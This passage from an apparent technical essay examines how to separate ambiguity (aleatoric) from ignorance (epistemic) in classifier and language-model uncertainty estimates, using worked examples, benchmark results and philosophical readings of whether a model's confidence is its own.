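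On ImageNet, the correlation between the estimates of ambiguity and ignorance was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. ICLR Blogposts gives the overall range as 0.8 to 0.999. A user who saw both estimates would learn little more than from one.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested the aleatoric and epistemic estimates on each other's tasks. The aleatoric task was to predict how much people had disagreed about each photograph. The epistemic task was to find the corrupted photographs in an even mix of corrupted and normal ones. The corruption was strong enough to reduce accuracy by 27%. On ImageNet, the epistemic estimates predicted human disagreement notably well, and the aleatoric estimates were almost always better than the epistemic ones at finding corrupted photographs.

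Softmax accounts for some of the correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Suppose an ensemble has two networks, whose scores for "cast" exceed their scores for "no cast" by 3 and 5. They give "cast" probabilities of 95% and 99%, so the aleatoric estimate is 0.17 bits and the epistemic estimate is 0.01. On another scan the differences are −1 and 1, so the probabilities are 27% and 73%, and the estimates are 0.84 and 0.16 bits. The differences are 2 apart on both scans, but softmax turns that gap into a smaller difference in probability when both networks are confident in the same label. Both estimates therefore tend to rise as the average prediction approaches 50%.

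One way to separate ambiguity from ignorance is to estimate them with different methods. The Mahalanobis method measures how far a photograph lies from the training photographs in a network's internal layers. It was the best at finding corrupted photographs, and its scores were unrelated to human disagreement. When Mucsányi and colleagues paired it with the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions, the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15. But they had tuned the method on corruptions of the same strength as in the test, and its lead disappeared on stronger ones.

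Distance from the training data also doesn't detect the kind of ignorance in the X-ray example, because scans that a classifier hasn't learned to separate can still closely resemble its training data.

### Whether the correlation proves failure

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) argue in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that a correlation between estimates of ambiguity and ignorance does not by itself show that a method fails to separate them. If the photographs that people label differently are also the ones a network has learned least about, accurate estimates have to be correlated.

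Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated this. They say some correlation is inevitable because ImageNet has relatively few training photographs of the ambiguous kind, and they put the inevitable part at no more than 0.45. They got that figure by correlating people's disagreement with the models' epistemic estimates. This doesn't seem to work as an upper limit, because poor epistemic estimates would give a low correlation even if the true one were high. Nearly every method in the benchmark scored between 0.37 and 0.46 when its best available estimate was compared with the same human disagreement, so 0.45 is about as high as any estimate got.

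The corrupted photographs are better evidence. Mucsányi and colleagues treat people's original labels as still valid at this level of corruption, so the ambiguity hasn't changed much, but the network classifies the images less well. A good aleatoric estimate should therefore hardly change, yet the actual aleatoric estimate changed in a more useful way than the epistemic one.

De Jong and colleagues apply the same idea systematically, by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time:

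1. Train the same model on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data. Only the epistemic estimate should change.
2. Train it with the labels of 0% to 100% of the examples shuffled, in steps of ten points. Only the aleatoric estimate should change, except perhaps when nearly all the labels are random.

In each experiment, they correlate the average of each estimate with the model's error rate. Two of the four correlations should be 1 and the other two should be 0. The overall score is the average distance from these ideals, so 0 is perfect. They point out that tests that check only the correlations that should be 1 are easy to pass, because total uncertainty rises in both experiments. Using a perfect measure of total uncertainty for both estimates would score 0.5.

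The experiments used four datasets (two of images, one of wines and one of brain signals) and four ways of producing varied predictions. The entropy split averaged between 0.36 and 0.46, depending on the method. A split based on the variance of the raw scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.73, which is worse than using total uncertainty to measure both ambiguity and ignorance.

The table gives their results for three ensembles that used the entropy split. For ImageNet, the third and fourth rows give the size of the correlation but not its direction.

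| Correlation | Ideal | ImageNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate with error from label noise | 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Epistemic estimate with error from lack of data | 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Aleatoric estimate with error from lack of data | 0 | 0.95 | −0.90 | at least 0.90 |
| Epistemic estimate with error from label noise | 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 | at least 0.90 |
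| Overall score | 0 | 0.248 | 0.332 | 0.545 |

On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed both of its tests, which contradicts the claim that no method works. The aleatoric estimate failed badly, which agrees with the result on corrupted photographs.

The pretrained ensemble did worse than using total uncertainty as the measure of both ambiguity and ignorance. Its three networks started from the same ImageNet weights and barely disagreed. De Jong and colleagues note that Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Starting from a pretrained network is common, so the bad result may be the more relevant one for many developers.

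These tests use correlation, which ignores scale, so an estimate could be far too small everywhere, as the ensemble's was on CIFAR-10H, and still have a correlation of 1. They also average over inputs, so a program that gave every photograph the same two numbers could get a perfect score, as long as the numbers changed correctly from one training run to the next. De Jong and colleagues accept that success on a whole dataset doesn't guarantee success on single examples, which matters to a hospital that needs to know which scans are ambiguous.

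### Poor estimators or poor definitions

ICLR Blogposts argues that better estimators wouldn't fully solve the problem. It cites a statistical analysis showing that observation noise and estimation error interact even in the prediction interval of a simple linear model, so they don't add up as separate parts. It also quotes Hüllermeier and colleagues as saying that an agent who is epistemically uncertain is also uncertain about the aleatoric uncertainty.

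The forecaster who starts from a uniform prior and counts doctors' votes shows how much this matters, because the calculation is exact and doesn't rely on an estimator that could be faulty. The table gives the two parts of the entropy split, in bits, for two scans as votes come in.

| Votes so far | Unanimous scan: aleatoric | Unanimous scan: epistemic | Evenly split scan: aleatoric | Evenly split scan: epistemic |
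|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

The unanimous scan has no real ambiguity, but its aleatoric estimate starts at 0.72 and falls with the epistemic estimate as data accumulate, so their rank correlation is 1. For the evenly split scan, the aleatoric estimate rises while the epistemic estimate falls, so the correlation is −1. Even this ideal forecaster would fail de Jong and colleagues' requirement that the aleatoric estimate not change with more data.

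Part of the failure comes from the definition, under which the aleatoric estimate can't be accurate until the model has learned a lot about the input. The rest comes from the estimators. A correct calculation wouldn't depend on whether three networks started from the same weights. When de Jong and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate rose with more data. An ideal forecaster's estimate should fall, because people agree about most of those photographs. Overfitting is a likely reason for the rise. Networks that make many passes over a few photographs can memorise them and become confident about everything, which makes the aleatoric estimate too low when there is little data.

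### A case in which the ambiguity is known

In *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data by drawing points from three overlapping bell-shaped clouds, one for each label. Because they know the formula for the clouds, they can calculate exactly how mixed the labels are at any position.

Zargarbashi and colleagues mainly study conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. One version refits the model once for each possible label of a new input. They noticed that these refits contain information about the model's ignorance. If the model's probability for "cast" jumps after it trains on this scan with the label "cast", nothing it had learned before constrained the prediction. They call the size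 of the jump "formability". For a Bayesian learner, the jump multiplied by the label's probability before the refit equals the variance, as in the formula for resilience. For an ordinary network, this is only an approximation.

In one experiment, the test input moved in a straight line from the point midway between the three clouds, through the centre of one cloud and out the other side. Ambiguity runs from 0, where the label is certain, to 1, where all three labels are equally likely. The entropy of the model's prediction is rescaled so that its maximum is also 1. The last column is the sum of the variances for the three labels.

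| Position of the input | Real ambiguity | Entropy of the prediction | Variance from refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the three clouds | 0.994 | 0.92 | 0.166 |
| Centre of one cloud | 0.079 | 0.32 | 0.024 |
| Far from all the data | 0 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

The entropy is close to its maximum at both ends of the path. High entropy is correct at the first point, because the label there is a coin flip. At the last point the label is certain, and the entropy is high only because the model has no data there. The refits distinguish the two cases. Far from the data, the model gives each label a probability of about a third, and training on any one label raises that label's probability to about 0.7. The total variance is therefore 3 × 0.33 × 0.37, or about 0.37, more than twice the value at the coin flip.

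Another path runs between two of the clouds and away from the third. Far enough along it, the label becomes an even split between two labels and stays that way. Over that stretch, the entropy rose from 0.69 to 0.99 while the ambiguity stayed at 0.50, so the whole increase came from ignorance.

The high entropy far from the data depends on the type of model. This one uses bumps that fade with distance, so its scores level off and its probabilities become nearly equal. Many neural networks instead give one class a high probability far from their training data, so their entropy would be low there and just as uninformative about what they have learned.

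Refitting can detect a shortage of data near an input, but it can't detect a distinction that the model has never learned to make. This experiment can't expose that weakness because the clouds really overlap, so the model isn't missing any feature that would separate the labels. The X-ray classifier is missing one. After a thousand scans it can't distinguish, one more label hardly changes its 50% prediction, so the variance from refitting is close to zero and the scans seem ambiguous. An ensemble also detects a shortage of data, but it has the same weakness if all its members miss the same feature.

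On real images and on a network of linked documents, the refits were often about as good as the best existing methods at predicting which answers would be wrong. This is useful, but it doesn't test whether the method separates ambiguity from ignorance, since either can cause a wrong answer. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it refits the model for every candidate label of each new input.

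### Adjusting the two parts separately

Developers who have already trained an ensemble can try to correct the balance afterwards. Ordinary temperature scaling has only one constant. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two. If z_m is the list of raw scores from network m, and z̄ is the average over all the networks, the adjusted scores are

z_m′ = [z̄ + c₂ (z_m − z̄)] / c₁

c₁ is a temperature applied to each network, and mainly changes the aleatoric part. c₂ scales how far the networks' scores are from their average, which changes the epistemic part. Heiss and colleagues then average the networks' probabilities as usual, and choose the two constants that give the lowest logarithmic penalty on held-out data.

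Suppose c₁ is 0.8, c₂ is 2, and the ensemble has two networks. On one scan, both networks give "cast" a logit 1 higher than the alternative, so its average probability is 73%. On another scan, one network gives "cast" a logit 3 higher and the other gives it a logit 1 lower, so its average probability is 61%.

| | Score differences | Before | Adjusted differences | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks agree | 1 and 1 | 73% | 1.25 and 1.25 | 78% |
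| Networks disagree | 3 and −1 | 61% | 6.25 and −3.75 | 51% |

The first forecast becomes more confident and the second less so, which no single temperature could do.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. The ensembles contained 5 or 50 language models, such as versions of BERT and GPT-2, with at most 770 million parameters each. They also tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of small greyscale pictures. Compared with existing corrections, JUCAL reduced the logarithmic penalty by up to 15% and the size of the label sets needed to include the right answer with high probability by up to 20%. On most of the text datasets, a JUCAL-adjusted ensemble of 5 did better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50, which takes about ten times as much computation to run.

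The adjusted estimates also behaved roughly as they should when the amount of training data changed. With ten times as much data, the epistemic estimate fell on all six text tasks for the ensembles of 50, and on five of the six for the ensembles of 5. The aleatoric estimate usually showed no systematic decline. This is encouraging because the aleatoric estimate is the one that failed de Jong and colleagues' test. However, this test is much weaker because it compared only two amounts of data, while theirs compared seven.

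The gains show that disagreement between networks is a good guide to which forecasts need softening, but not that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates have the right sizes. Heiss and colleagues fit the constants to single labels, and the penalty depends only on the averaged forecast, so the difficulty that Bengs and colleagues identified applies here too. Suppose one network puts "cast" ahead by 2 on a scan and the other puts it behind by 2. Setting c₂ to 2 and leaving c₁ at 1 changes these differences to 4 and −4. The average is 50% either way, so any label for this scan fits both settings equally well. But the aleatoric estimate drops from 0.53 bits to 0.13, and the epistemic estimate rises from 0.47 to 0.87. The constants are therefore determined by their effect on other inputs, which reveals the right split for this scan only if the same two constants suit every input.

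Two labels per scan would help separate ambiguity from ignorance. The ensemble implies that two doctors would agree about such scans 79% of the time before the adjustment and 96% afterwards. With even a modest set of paired labels, a developer could choose c₁ and c₂ by the penalty on pairs, and so use data to inform the split itself, without changing JUCAL's formula.

### Language models and questions with several right answers

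When a language model writes an answer instead of choosing from a list, developers often measure its uncertainty by computing the entropy of its probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word), or by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the different answers. Both methods rely on the assumption that a model that has learned the answer will give it consistently.

The entropy of a model's answers can indicate ignorance when a question has one right answer, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" A model that has learned the answer outputs Canberra every time, while one that hasn't might divide its answers evenly among Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. But "Name one of the Beatles" has four right answers. If people choose evenly among them, a model that matches people perfectly will also have an entropy of 2 bits, even though it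 isn't ignorant of the answer.

Ambiguous questions can make entropy much worse at detecting errors. Suppose a developer uses entropy to detect when a model is guessing, and the model's guesses always spread evenly over four answers. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen guess has higher entropy than a randomly chosen prediction on a question the model understands, counting ties as half. If every question has one right answer, predictions on the understood questions have zero entropy and the score is 1. If every question has four equally common right answers, those predictions have the same entropy as guesses and the score is 0.5, no better than chance. If the understood questions are split evenly between the two kinds, the score is 0.75.

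Low entropy misleads in the opposite direction. A model that always answers "Ringo" when asked to name a Beatle looks completely certain and is never wrong, but as a forecast of what people would say, its probability for "Ringo" is 75 percentage points too high.

Semantic entropy, a popular refinement, groups answers that mean the same thing before measuring their variety, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" don't count as disagreement. It doesn't help when the question asks for a member of the Beatles, because "Ringo" and "Paul" mean different things and are both right.

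Tests in which every question has one right answer won't show whether a method separates ambiguity from ignorance. Zargarbashi and colleagues tried their refitting method on small Llama and Qwen models, using four-option questions from general knowledge and medical exams and replacing each full refit with a single small training step. They say it is still an open question how to define formability clearly for language models. Heiss and colleagues' text classifiers also pick from a fixed list of labels, and they leave extending JUCAL to chatbots for future work. Even on simple questions with known answers, the standard ways of scoring uncertainty methods can favour ones that do poorly when people judge the answers, according to ICLR Blogposts.

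Pair prediction can tell the two questions apart. If a model has learned from pairs of people's answers, then giving it one person's answer of "Ringo" shouldn't change its prediction of a second person's answer. Giving it a knowledgeable person's answer of "Canberra" should raise the probability it gives Canberra, unless it had already learned that answer. Johnson and colleagues' experiment with the digits of π relied on this difference, but it used a small model trained on paired answers. An ordinary chatbot hasn't been trained this way, and it might repeat an answer in its prompt for reasons unrelated to what it has learned about the question.

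## Whether the uncertainty belongs to the model

Suppose a hospital collects labels from two doctors for each scan and finds that the doctors always agree on the scans its classifier puts at 50%. The 50% then comes from something the classifier hasn't learned. Whether the 50% is the classifier's own uncertainty depends on what "own" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

On the frequency reading, a number expresses a model's uncertainty if it matches a frequency, such as how often the model is right or how often doctors say "cast". On the functional reading, the number has to change with what the model has learned and guide what the model does, for example whether it answers or declines. On the mental reading, the number represents a degree of belief, as a doctor's number would.

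The program that gives every scan 30% is perfectly calibrated, but nobody would call the 30% its own uncertainty. A lift that weighs its passengers and doesn't move when overloaded contains a quantity that tracks their weight and controls its behaviour, yet few people would conclude that the lift has beliefs.

### Whether language models have credences

The mental reading comes up mostly with language models, because they can answer when asked how sure they are. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who attribute credences to these models mean it literally. They also argue that such credences plausibly exist, although the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if they exist, the usual ways of measuring them may fail.

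Keeling and Street defend the literal interpretation against two alternatives. The first is that a credence is shorthand for the probability of the next word, but researchers also attribute confidence about many other kinds of facts. The second is that a credence is a useful number that engineers extract without caring what happens inside the model. Keeling and Street reply that many of these researchers want models to be honest about their internal states, and worry that a model could become calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a state that the number could misreport. This is good evidence of what those researchers mean, but a clinic that uses the number to decide which moles to refer needs only the frequency reading.

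Keeling and Street set aside models' self-reports as evidence that the credences exist, because training teaches models to mimic human language. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers inside a network, provide better evidence. A probe can predict better than chance whether a sentence the model is processing is true, so the model's internal state contains information about truth. But a probe would also succeed if the model had something like desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees.

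Philosophers still disagree about whether the uncertainty belongs to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models do well by several leading theories of what it takes to represent the world. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, see no consensus, and object that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating something as true in order to act. A doctor who doubts that a bone is broken might still accept that it is and put on a cast to be safe. Because belief responds to evidence and acceptance responds to what is at stake, a test would have to change the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed. If a model's confidence in a diagnosis fell when someone told it that mistakes would have serious consequences, that confidence would look more like acceptance.

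Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four tests for a belief-like state. It should be accurate, cohere with the model's other such states, occur across different subjects, and help produce the model's behaviour. Language models are known to be weak on coherence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni showing that the credences models report break basic axioms of probability. Giving 70% to a claim and 50% to its denial, for example, would break them. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. Even if they don't, a user can't treat 70% and 50% as one set of odds, because they add up to more than 100%.

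### Three ways to measure a credence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Keeling and Street object that a language model draws its words at random according to their probabilities, so it might reply "75%" once and "90%" the next time. This objection seems limited, because averaging many replies would remove most of the randomness, and people's reports vary too. Keeling and Street also see no mechanism that would tie the average to a credence, which is a harder problem.

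Another method is to ask the question itself many times and count the answers. Suppose a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 40 of 100 trials, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25. By this method, its credence in Fincher would be about 40%. But the counts depend on settings that the user chooses. One common setting, top-p, limits the model to the smallest set of most likely words whose total probability exceeds p. If each name is a single word, a p of 0.5 leaves only Fincher and Coppola, and Fincher's share rises to 53%. A p of 0.3 leaves only Fincher, and his share rises to 100%. Lowering the temperature also raises Fincher's share.

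Keeling and Street suggest a reasonable fix, sampling from the full distribution at the training temperature, but they still find no positive reason to think that the counts reveal a credence. With those settings, the counts for one-word answers approach the model's output probabilities, so any problem with those probabilities also affects this method.

The third method reads the output probabilities directly. The difficulty is that a model assigns them to tokens, while a credence concerns a proposition. Suppose someone asks whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model gives 50% to "Yes", 10% to "yes" and "sure" together, 15% to "No", 12% to "probably" and 13% to irrelevant words. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such numbers into a credence:

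| Rule | Credence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Use the probability of "Yes" | 50% | Ignores other ways of saying yes |
| Add up all the ways of saying yes | 60% | Yes and no together make only 75% |
| Divide by the total for yes and no | 80% | Ignores "probably", which also expresses an attitude |

They see no obvious way to combine a 12% probability of the word "probably" with a 60% probability of yes. They also point out that rewording a question can change the probabilities without changing its meaning.

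Multiple-choice questions avoid much of the trouble with synonyms, but the way the options are presented can still affect the answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports that reordering the four options changed the accuracy and confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o. An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, so there are no synonyms whose probabilities need to be added up, but someone still has to decide which proposition each label stands for.

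### What the numbers track and what they guide

Several experiments have since looked for the mechanism that Keeling and Street found missing, at least on the functional reading. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave simple visual tasks to models that accept images, such as deciding which of two patches had more contrast. They measured the gap between the raw scores of the two answers. If the gap reflects noisy evidence about the picture, it should be small when the model gets an easy picture wrong, because the noise will usually have been only just large enough to change the answer. If it reflects only how easy the picture looks, it should be large on easy pictures whether the answer is right or wrong.

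The results fit the noisy-evidence account. As the pictures in the contrast task got easier, the gap grew when the model was right and shrank when it was wrong. The full pattern disappeared on complex visual reasoning, although the gap still helped to predict which answers were right. The experimenters had fixed a correct answer for each picture in the simple tasks, so the result concerns hard questions rather than disputed ones.

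The experiments on declining to answer test whether confidence guides behaviour. GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and got 63.7% right. It was then given the same questions with a fifth option for declining, which it chose 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline. An extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points, an effect roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty.

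Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also intervened on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal numbers. They made the pattern by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to declining with questions on which that preference was weak. Adding it moved the rate of declining from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other. They present this as causal evidence that confidence drives the choice, but a pattern made this way should change the rate almost by construction. The prediction from first-round confidence seems better evidence, because that confidence came before the choice.

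The confidence a model states in words behaves differently from its output probabilities. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) measured how well each separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four models and two sets of questions, output probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80, while stated confidence scored 0.53 to 0.65. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was right. After Kumaran removed everything stated confidence shared with output probabilities, the remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it predicted correctness little better than chance.

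The two halves of the functional reading can therefore diverge. Output probabilities are the better guide to what these models have learned, but stated confidence has an additional connection to what they do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that a model's internal state just before it answers contains nearly all the information in both numbers, and more than either contains alone. If the model has an uncertainty of its own in the functional sense, each number probably reflects only part of it.

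### The biased coin

Wagner and Abend raise a different problem, which is that the right output probability depends on what the model is supposed to do. Their example is a coin that favours heads. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, but texts about coin tosses say "heads" 75% of the time because people like the word.

| Task | Ideal output | Probability of outputting "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a text as people would write it | "Heads" or "tails", as often as texts have them | 75% |
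| Predict the toss | "Heads" every time | 100% |
| State the coin's bias | "60% heads, 40% tails" | Not needed, because the answer contains the 60% |

If a coin lands heads on 60% of tosses, a model that predicts heads every time is right 60% of the time. If the model instead predicted heads on 60% of tosses, to match the coin, it would be right on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of them. A developer who rewards correct predictions therefore pushes the model's output probability for heads towards 100%, even if the model has learned the coin's bias exactly.

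Wagner and Abend think that language models go through a similar change. Early training teaches them to continue texts, and later training rewards good answers. Researchers often find that the later training makes output probabilities overconfident. Wagner and Abend think this finding misunderstands what the probabilities are for, since the probability of giving an answer was never supposed to equal its chance of being right. Using the probabilities from before the later training wouldn't help much, because texts are a biased record of the world. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely write that a banana is yellow.

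Their remedy is to have the model state the probability as its answer. Reporting 60% is then accurate, so rewarding accuracy no longer discourages it. They call this second-order prediction, although the output is an ordinary distribution, not a distribution over distributions. They accept that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities and that a long list of options is awkward to put into words. They think better models can fix these faults, whereas fixing output probabilities would require different data or a different training objective.

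The argument doesn't apply to the X-ray classifier, whose training already rewards accurate estimates of how the labels are distributed. Wagner and Abend make an exception for models trained specifically to estimate probabilities.

A stated probability of 50% is also ambiguous. A language model could explain it in words, by saying either that half the doctors would order a cast or that they would all agree but it can't tell whether they would order one. This is an advantage over giving the number alone. But the difficulty that Bengs and colleagues found applies to words too, so training on single labels can't reward the model for choosing the correct statement.

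### Which numbers match people's labels

There is evidence that stated probabilities work better than repeated sampling when the target is how people's labels divide. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) used comments and chatbot answers that several people had labelled for hate speech, emotion or helpfulness. They compared asking a model what share of annotators would give a label with asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the replies. Across 120 comparisons, the stated shares were closer than the counted ones to the human shares 92.5% of the time on a random sample, and 98.3% of the time on items that had divided annotators sharply. The stated shares were better at predicting the majority label only 28.3% of the time.

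The counting method was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the best reply to a request for the most likely label is the same label every time, as with the coin. The counts therefore had little chance of matching a split. The result supports Wagner and Abend's account of what such counts measure, but it doesn't show that the model's internal scores lack information about disagreement. The sharply divided items could also have as few as five labels each, so choosing items by their observed split will include some on which a small panel divided by chance.

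Other studies mostly agree. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites findings that output probabilities are much more concentrated than human opinion, and that stated distributions match it better. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that stated distributions tended to be more accurate than repeated simulated answers on nine tasks. The main exceptions were models built to imitate human behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when it simulated individual people and last when it stated the distribution. This is consistent with Wagner and Abend's theory, because sampling should work for a model whose training data accurately record what individuals chose.

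Neither method is close to solving the problem. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes recent work in which language models' label distributions only partly reproduced human disagreement, and results varied between models. Ni and colleagues also found that training models to reason towards answers a computer can check made them worse on the sharply divided items, where they beat comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step improved their estimates in 70% of comparisons. The harm therefore seems to come from training on questions with one right answer rather than from reasoning itself.

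Output probabilities are often better than stated confidence at indicating the chance that an answer is right. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) had language models classify news and used the results to choose investments. Confidence computed from output probabilities identified the more accurate predictions and improved risk-adjusted returns by about 20%, while stated confidence was biased and gave no comparable gain. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports cases in which stated confidence was close to chance at identifying errors, although probes of the same models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. These results weaken the case for Wagner and Abend's recommendation to use stated probabilities for facts as well as opinions. They don't refute it, because stated probabilities can all be far too high and still rank answers correctly.

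### Numbers rescaled with outside data

Engineers often correct a model's probabilities with data it was not trained on. Suppose a classifier gives "cast" a probability of 88%. An engineer compares many such forecasts with doctors' labels and chooses a temperature of 2, which lowers the forecast to 73%. It is debatable whether the 73% expresses the classifier's uncertainty or the engineer's.

The use of outside data doesn't settle whether the uncertainty belongs to the model, because the classifier's original 88% also came from labels that people supplied. The order of events doesn't settle it either, because the engineer could divide the weights of the classifier's last layer by 2, and the program would then output 73% without a separate correction. The boundary between the model and the correction is therefore partly a matter of convention.

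The 73% depends on both the classifier and the engineer. The classifier determines which scans get higher probabilities than others, and the engineer supplies one constant for all of them, based on knowledge of how far to trust the classifier. The same classifier can get different constants for different targets, such as majority labels and people's votes, although what it has learned about the scans doesn't change. If the engineer instead replaced every forecast with a count of doctors' votes on that scan, the classifier would contribute nothing.

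On the frequency reading, the corrected probability is better if it matches the chosen frequency more closely. On the mental reading, it may no longer express the classifier's own uncertainty. For example, if a friend always exaggerates and you privately lower "88% sure" to 73%, then 73% is your credence, not your friend's.

The functional reading depends on which number affects the model's behaviour. In the experiments on declining, Kumaran and colleagues found that rescaled probabilities predicted GPT-4o's choices much better than raw ones, explaining 15.3% of the variation instead of 6.3%. They suggest that rescaling gives a better view of the model's internal confidence. But rescaling may simply spread out the same information. The temperature was 4.1, so the raw probabilities must have bunched up near 100%. With two options, score differences of 4 and 8 give raw probabilities of 98.2%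 and 99.97%, which a statistical model can barely distinguish. Rescaling turns them into 73% and 88%, which could improve the prediction even if nothing in GPT-4o corresponds to either number.

### Imitating a calibrated speaker

Keeling and Street quote Stephanie Lin and colleagues' warning that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". Suppose a doctor reads wrist scans correctly 90% of the time and ankle scans 60% of the time, and reports those levels of confidence. A model learns to report the same confidence as the doctor but classifies the scans differently, and is right on 60% of wrists and 90% of ankles. With equal numbers of each, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so it looks calibrated overall. But it is wrong on 40% of the scans for which it reports 90% confidence. Its confidence matches the doctor's accuracy on each type of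 scan, so it doesn't help identify the model's own errors.

If the model copies both the doctor's answers and the doctor's confidence, it will be calibrated on wrists and ankles separately, which satisfies the frequency reading. Testing the functional reading requires changing what the model has learned while keeping the doctor's behavior fixed. Developers could train another copy without any wrist scans, but with the same record of how sure the doctor usually sounds about wrists. If this copy still reports 90% on wrists, it is repeating the doctor's usual confidence. If its confidence drops along with its accuracy, the number tracks what the model itself has learned, even if it learned the wording from the doctor.

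Some evidence suggests that language models do more than repeat such habits. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced the flow of information inside a model by blocking and swapping parts of it. The model gathered information about confidence from its answer, stored it just after the answer, and retrieved it when asked how confident it was. The stored information also predicted stated confidence better than output probabilities alone did. A model that only repeated what people usually say about a topic wouldn't need to use its own answer. But the model might still be estimating how sure a person who gave that answer would sound, which would be a subtler kind of imitation.

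When doctors dispute the labels, the classifier's whole task is to imitate them as a group. A classifier that matches π(x) exactly does this perfectly and has no ignorance about how they split. Johnson and colleagues' test with pairs of answers can detect such ignorance without relying on how confident anyone sounds.

### Which readings an image classifier can satisfy

On the mental reading, we can ask whether a model reports its confidence honestly, but this question hardly arises for an ordinary image classifier. Softmax makes the classifier's probabilities add up to 1 whatever the scores are, so their sum is no evidence of coherent beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein's test also requires a model to show the same kind of state across different subjects, which a classifier that classifies only X-rays can't do.

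An image classifier can satisfy the frequency reading, but only for a chosen frequency, such as doctors' votes or biopsy results.

The functional reading matters for deciding whether more training would help and which scans the system should pass to a doctor. An ordinary classifier's probability tracks what it has learned when every scan has one right label, but not reliably when doctors disagree. The probability also has little effect on what the classifier does, since it gives the same top label at 51% as at 99%. A hospital can fix both problems by training the classifier on pairs of labels and referring scans with a high estimated variance to a doctor. At least on scans like those in its training data, the combined system then has a number that tracks what it hasn't learned and changes what it does, without anyone having to decide whether it believes anything.
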